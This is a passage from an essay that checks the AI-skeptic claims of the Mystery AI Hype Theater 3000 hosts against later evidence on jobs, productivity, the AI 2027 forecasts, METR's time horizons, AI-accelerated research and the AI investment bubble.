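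She also complained that the paper compared GPT-4's labels with the human ones but didn't report how well the humans agreed with each other, which is the first thing to check when the data consist of people's judgments. She added that the definition makes little sense for some jobs, because a kindergarten teacher who finished the school day in half the time would teach the children less.

The second estimate came from Goldman Sachs, which suggested that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Its economists took an existing scale of task difficulty and assumed that AI could do the listed kinds of work up to level 4. Bender pointed out that they had no evidence connecting that scale to what AI can do. She also noticed that their explanation of how generative AI works described an older technique for generating images.

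All of this criticism of the methods held up. But Hanna misdescribed OpenAI's finding by saying that about 19 percent of jobs were "to be completely replaced". The paper's figure was for jobs with half their tasks exposed, and its definition of exposure deliberately didn't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them. It was an estimate of what LLMs could speed up, so it isn't refuted when people keep their jobs.

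The largest early study of actual use suggests that LLMs had delivered far less than the word "exposed" might imply. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to their employment records. They found that users saved about 3 percent of their time on average, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour week, with no significant effect on earnings or hours. The estimates had a weak basis, as the hosts said, but whether they were also wrong is *unresolved*, because OpenAI's researchers had guessed that real savings would fall short of their threshold, and their wider measure included software that nobody had built yet. Goldman's outlook became much less dramatic. By July 2026 it was projecting that AI would add only about half a percentage point to US unemployment, according to *Closing the AI Hype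 Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026).

### The WIRED forecast

The hosts' clearest dated forecast is an essay for WIRED's feature on the year ahead. Bender dates the Japanese edition to 21 December 2025 in *Media*, her list of publications and press coverage. Its title translates roughly as "AI's productivity gains will end as an illusion". That could mean that the gains won't appear in the economy during 2026, or that they aren't real even for the people who report them.

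Company surveys support the hosts' claims. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and about 80 percent reported that AI had no measurable effect on jobs or productivity over three years, according to Storm. The firms still expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, according to Slashdot's *Thousands of CEOs Just Admitted AI Had No Impact On Employment* (2026). *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) covers a survey in which executives gave similar answers about the effect so far. But answers about the past three years mostly concern older and weaker models, so they are a poor test of a forecast about 2026.

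National statistics are harder to interpret. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and took this as a sign that investment in AI was starting to pay off (Slashdot, February 2026). But productivity is output divided by labor, so it also rises when companies cut workers they didn't need. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* favors that explanation, because the pattern across industries looks like firms cutting staff they had kept through 2020 and 2021. In October 2026, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo saw "still no signs of AI boosting productivity growth", according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026).

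The essay's claim is *unresolved* as a forecast about the whole economy, though it looks better than predictions of an immediate boom. If the claim is that nobody really gains, it was already wrong when the hosts made it, because a well-known study had found that customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour. Social Europe's article also discusses that study.

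"Illusion" does fit one finding, though. In early 2025 the evaluation group METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterward believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. If people can be that wrong about their own work, surveys asking whether AI saves time are weak evidence. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* reports that managers say AI makes them more productive, while workers don't.

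Part of the explanation is the time it takes to check the output. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand and ten minutes with an LLM. If finding the mistakes takes another fifty minutes, the writer has saved nothing, but may remember only the ten minutes. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, calls this the verification burden, and adds that people know when they have finished writing but not when they have finished checking. The burden varies enormously, since a programmer can run a test suite in seconds, while a lawyer has to look up every case. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding from Feigh's argument that AI is more trouble than it's worth.

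Time saved with AI can also turn into more work. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye followed 200 employees at a US technology company from April to December 2025 and found that AI intensified their work. People ran several tasks at once and revived projects they had long put off. Willison (2026) recognized this pattern from his own programming. The employer may have gained output from this even if employees' hours did not fall.

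The hosts have been least convincing about programming. The Podbean notes for one episode list the usefulness of LLMs for programming among several "key myths". That was defensible for experienced programmers working on code they knew well after METR found in early 2025 that AI slowed them down. When METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, the returning programmers appeared to be faster with AI, but so many people avoided tasks they would have to do without it that METR considered the estimate unreliable. The size of the gain is uncertain, but the earlier slowdown is no longer a good guide to what coding tools do.

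### How useless tools could cost jobs

In the January 2024 episode, the hosts argued that LLMs couldn't do people's jobs but that companies might replace people with them anyway. A critic could call these claims inconsistent. LPE Project published the opposite view, that automation cuts jobs by making each worker more productive, so a technology that doesn't raise productivity shouldn't cause an "AI-induced job apocalypse".

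The hosts' position is consistent, however, because an employer acts on what it expects a tool to do, and may learn slowly or never that it was wrong if somebody else suffers the consequences. Hanna read out a post reporting that the language-learning company Duolingo had laid off many of its contract translators and kept the rest to review AI translations. Bender argued that learners are in no position to notice a bad translation. If she was right about the quality, the company saved money, the translators lost work, and the product got worse. The warning that companies would cut jobs this way held up, since some already were. How many jobs have been lost is *unresolved*.

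Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that hiring for junior roles in AI-exposed fields had fallen by roughly 16 percent. The decline could mean that AI does junior work well, that employers merely believe it does, or that these fields had hired too many people during the pandemic. The firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to reduce their employment by only 0.7 percent over three years.

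Each explanation implies a different outcome after the cuts. If the tools work, companies that cut staff should maintain their output and quality without rehiring. If employers were fooled, complaints and errors should rise, and some of the jobs should return, perhaps as cheaper contract work. If AI is only an excuse, companies that barely use it should be cutting similar jobs at a similar rate. Researchers would need to follow individual companies for a few years to tell these explanations apart. Surveying executives wouldn't be enough, because they may have been fooled or may be making the excuse.

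By August 2026 the hosts were leaning toward the last explanation. The summary of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Working 9 to Hype* (2026) argues that chief executives who blame layoffs on "AI innovation" are distracting people from job discrimination and the spread of gig work. That may well be true of many layoffs, but if a company would have fired the same people without ChatGPT, those layoffs can't also count as evidence for the 2024 warning.

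## Claims about general intelligence, forecasts and the AI business

AI companies justify much of their spending with the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Bender and Hanna regard the promise as a sales pitch. Their reasons are easiest to check in the episode of 21 April 2025, because it mocked *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which made dated forecasts. *AI 2027* imagined month by month how AI might take over programming, then AI research, and then everything else by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

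### The scenario's forecasts for 2025

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the forecast pace. A plain average of the 15 numerical predictions gives 75 percent, but the group averaged by category because seven of them concern computing power.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
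|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The coding forecast was much too high. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bug reports from open-source software and accepts a fix only if it passes the project's tests. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the best score to rise 13 points to 85 percent by the summer, but it rose only 2.5 points. By the end of the year it had reached 81 percent. Bender read the 85 percent forecast aloud on the show without commenting on it, though she would have been right to call it too high.

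One of the hosts' objections came from misreading the page. As the reader scrolls, a chart beside the text moves technologies from "science fiction" through "emerging tech" to "currently exists". Bender had scrolled to December 2025 when Hanna came to an item about AI that can "completely automate AI R&D" and said "which is not true". Hanna added that the chart showed AGI as already here, but Bender then read out its label, "emerging tech". Later, with the page at June 2027, Hanna read out the research automator as the latest technology to exist, so it can't have been listed as existing eighteen months earlier. Her denial gets no score because it rejected a claim that nobody had made.

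### "Actual programming"

In the scenario, by late 2026 AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches. Bender objected that this treated LLMs as "clearly steps away from being able to do actual programming", as if a degree taught only the syntax of programming languages, not software engineering, testing or algorithm design.

She was right about what a degree contains, and her doubts about the models were defensible in April 2025. The models could already fix about 72 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, but most programming work is much less clearly defined than a bug report that comes with tests. METR's trial from those months, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI, also supports her doubts.

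But Bender was disputing how close the models were to being able to program, which makes her remark a forecast. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it has a 50% chance of completing. Hanna guessed on the show, roughly correctly, that the term meant something like Marx's "socially necessary labor time" for a person with the right expertise.

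The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. A program can check the answers to these tasks, and models did worse on work where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

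Designing a good evaluation is closer to research than to programming, though, and Bender's own list included algorithm design. The linear programming algorithm that OpenAI released in November 2026 solved a problem that human algorithm designers had failed to solve for decades. Bender's remark is *overtaken* as a description of the models of early 2025, and it *failed* as a forecast. Hanna was more cautious, and seemed to grant the point about code ("writing code, sure") when the two reached the scenario's passage on jobs.

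### AI that speeds up AI research

The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research. Bender summarized this as AI getting good enough to do the research, after which it "just like takes off exponentially", and both hosts called the scenario science fiction. They were dismissing both a modest claim, that AI will speed up the research, and a much bolder one, that the gains will compound until AI surpasses everyone.

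There is now good evidence for the modest claim. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents finished, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The percentages cover only the tasks that people chose to hand over, so they don't show how much of OpenAI's research AI could do. People may also have handed over different work in October than in March.

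METR examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) summarized it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the speed-up.

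Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that, if METR is right, AI's speed-up of AI research is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The result surprised them, even though Lifland and Kokotajlo had both worked on that scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance by November. Their forecasts had moved later during 2025, then earlier by more than a year in Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and had barely changed in August. Bender had mocked the group's confidence in its near-term extrapolations, and she had a point, since the scenario was too fast for 2025 and, on this measure, too slow for 2026.

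The hosts' dismissal of the modest claim *failed*. Whether the gains will compound as the scenario describes is *unresolved* and will remain so until at least the end of 2027.

### Data centers and protesters

Hanna also doubted the scenario's figure for a training run in late 2025, which was 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, about 150 times the estimate for GPT-4. She asked for a source and asked whether Microsoft and many other companies weren't "already scaling back" their data centers.

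Her doubt about the training run held up. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project guessed that no leading company had yet trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released before the scenario came out. The group was very unsure of this because companies disclose so little about training.

The reason she gave, that many companies were cutting back, was mostly wrong. Microsoft had said that month that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, but it kept its overall spending plan, and its rivals were expanding. By late 2025 the big technology companies were on track to spend $400 billion on AI in a single year, according to the podcast episode *The 4 Things You Need for a Tech Bubble*, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had pledged more for 2026.

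The scenario also has 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington in late 2026. Hanna, who studies protest, said this "absolutely sent" her. She said people protest about jobs, the economy and other pressures in their lives, while the "stop AI" demonstrations she knew of drew about ten "nerds". She added that 10,000 is not even a large crowd for Washington.

The November 2026 elections are the best test so far, though voting isn't protesting. The summary of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) describes voters as having widely rejected "AI boosters and data center buildout". On the hosts' own account, many Americans did object to the AI industry in particular. But data centers also use land, water and electricity, and people who vote against one because of their power bills are behaving as Hanna said they would. Election results don't show which motive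 voters had, so her claim is *unresolved*. The forecast of the Washington protest is also unresolved, because it has until the end of December.

### o3 and Altman's "Reflections"

Three months before the *AI 2027* episode, the hosts discussed o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, and its score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. Each puzzle in the benchmark shows a few colored grids paired with their matching outputs, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, who created the puzzles, announced that o3 had scored 75.7 percent within the contest's computing limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing.

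In *Sam Altman's Fever Dream*, Bender and Hanna (2025) asked what the puzzles measured. Bender pointed out that o3 had trained on the public examples, and that skill at grid puzzles doesn't necessarily carry over to other tasks. Her points held up as an objection to treating o3's score as a sign of AGI. Chollet himself cautioned in his announcement that passing the test wouldn't amount to AGI.

Hanna guessed that OpenAI had engineered o3 "particularly for this ARC AGI challenge, if I'm not wrong." She was wrong, because OpenAI announced the same day that o3 also far outperformed earlier models at fixing software bugs and solving research-level mathematics problems. Bender argued that ChatGPT can't be running anything like a program, since it takes the same time to answer an arithmetic question however long the calculation should take. That was a reasonable point about older chatbots, but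 o3 could spend more computation on a problem, and the two scores in the announcement showed that this helped.

The hosts' worst judgment in the episode came in an aside, when Hanna complained that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had become engrossed in LLM "nonsense", and Bender called this "super disappointing". Tao was interested in using LLMs to solve mathematical problems, and the judgment that he was wasting his time *failed*. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*.

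The second half of the episode was about "Reflections", a blog post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. He also wrote that in 2025 AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". Hanna asked what the last phrase meant, a fair question since Altman gave no measure. His forecast was about half right. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning at a rate of $500 million a year by September 2025, but general-purpose agents attracted few users, and most companies still reported no measurable effect of AI on their productivity. Bender asked rhetorically which real-world applications were "worth anything". AI assistants that made customer-support agents faster were already at least one answer.

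### OpenAI's business model and the bubble

In *AGI Funny Business (Model)*, from December 2024, Bender and Hanna (2024) discussed OpenAI's founding with the technology journalist Brian Merchant. They argued that AGI had been the company's only business plan, and that once built, it was supposed to work out how to make money. Altman had told an audience in 2019 that OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return. The claim held up as history, although the plan dates from 2019, not from the launch in 2015, when OpenAI was a nonprofit that relied on donors.

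Hanna's joke that AI companies might "maybe someday" draw revenue from paying customers was out of date as a description of OpenAI in December 2024. OpenAI was already expecting about $3.7 billion in revenue for that year, along with a loss of about $5 billion. A year later its annualized revenue was about $20 billion. Anthropic's Claude Code alone had passed $2.5 billion a year in revenue by early 2026, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #192*, and its flotation was a great success.

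None of this shows that AI companies will make a profit. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to burn through $115 billion by 2029. If the hosts' claim is that the business will never pay for itself, that claim is *unresolved*.

Bender opened the December 2024 episode by saying everyone was waiting "for the AI bubble to finally pop". A bubble exists when investors pay far more for something than its future profits can justify. Many people outside the show share this worry, including Bateman, who in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* calls the AI boom the biggest investment mania in decades and warns that it could end in a stock market crash and a recession.

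Fast-growing revenue doesn't rule out a bubble, because investors can still be paying too much. Healthy profits at the big technology companies don't rule one out either, because the boom itself can raise the profits of companies that are paying for it. Amazon and Google, for example, own stakes in Anthropic and can book a gain when its valuation rises.

Few people who predict that the bubble will burst say what that would look like. A sensible minimum is that shares in the companies most dependent on AI lose half their value and don't recover within a year, while total spending on data centers falls. A brief panic wouldn't be enough, because it could pass without any lasting cut in investment. According to Mowshowitz, the stock market dropped so far in one such panic, in November 2026, that President Trump intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive.

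By this standard the bubble had not burst by December 2026. If Bender meant in 2024 that it would burst soon, the forecast *failed*. If she meant only that it would burst eventually, the forecast is *unresolved*, and being early doesn't make it wrong. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, publicly worried about "irrational exuberance" in December 1996. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index kept rising for more than three years, then crashed to below its level on the day he spoke. The internet was still useful, so a crash in AI shares wouldn't show that the hosts were right about the technology.

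### No definition and no path

*The AI Con* argues that AGI has no accepted definition and that there is no solid evidence of a path to it. These arguments often appear together but need to be assessed differently.

The point about definitions is accurate. The ARC Prize website, which the hosts read aloud in January 2025, rejects defining AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. It defines AGI instead as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve open-ended problems. Hanna reasonably asked why this was now the definition. But nothing an AI system does could settle how AGI should be defined, so as a claim about progress the point is *not testable*. It also gives the hosts no reason to think that progress has been slow, since that judgment would require a definition of AGI too.

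Testing the claim about a path requires choosing a destination, and Lifland and colleagues use AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That standard is demanding but fairly clear. Solid evidence of a path would be general-purpose models getting better at many kinds of difficult work, through methods that still have room to improve. When the book came out in May 2025, a skeptic could fairly say that most of the evidence came from benchmarks. Since then, models have proved major theorems, taken on much longer programming tasks and begun to speed up AI research, so the claim that there is no solid evidence is *overtaken*.

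Tadepalli points out that METR's assessment of Anthropic concerns only AI research. An AI that is superb at AI research might still need data from medicine, law or management to match the experts in those fields, and that data may be slow to collect. He also worries about work that can't be checked automatically, and the fact that models designed useless evaluations for METR suggests he is right to. Lifland and colleagues still put the chance that AI will surpass top experts before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Whether the present path leads that far is *unresolved*.

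Bender would probably reject this way of scoring. *AI 2027* has a footnote inviting readers who doubt that AI understands anything to substitute "behaves as if it understands". She objected that the two aren't equivalent, because it matters whether people know they are reading synthetic text. Knowing that does matter for how much they should trust the text, but forecasts about jobs or research depend on what the program does.

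### The hosts in autumn 2026

The hosts' position had changed very little by the autumn of 2026. In August they discussed Altman's statement that we are already in "the Singularity". The episode *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), recorded on 8 September, was about essays by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg on "superhuman AI". According to the show notes, the hosts set out to uncover the motives behind "some truly terrible writing". The notes also list the Navier–Stokes result under "Fresh AI Hell", as a case of OpenAI trying to take credit for Tristan Buckmaster's work. This complaint doesn't address whether AI can do the mathematics.

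The 16 November episode criticized leading Democrats for responding to the elections by moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" researchers, whom its summary calls "grifters". The episode's main texts included an Anthropic essay titled "When AI Builds Itself" and a permitting bill that critics regard as a gift to data center companies. The notes refer listeners to the *AI 2027* episode and to a June episode called "When the Bubble Bursts".

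Neither set of notes corrects anything the hosts said in 2025, though Bender and Hanna do publish corrections. In the notes to *Building Worlds Through Better Reading* (2025), they apologize for getting someone's name wrong.
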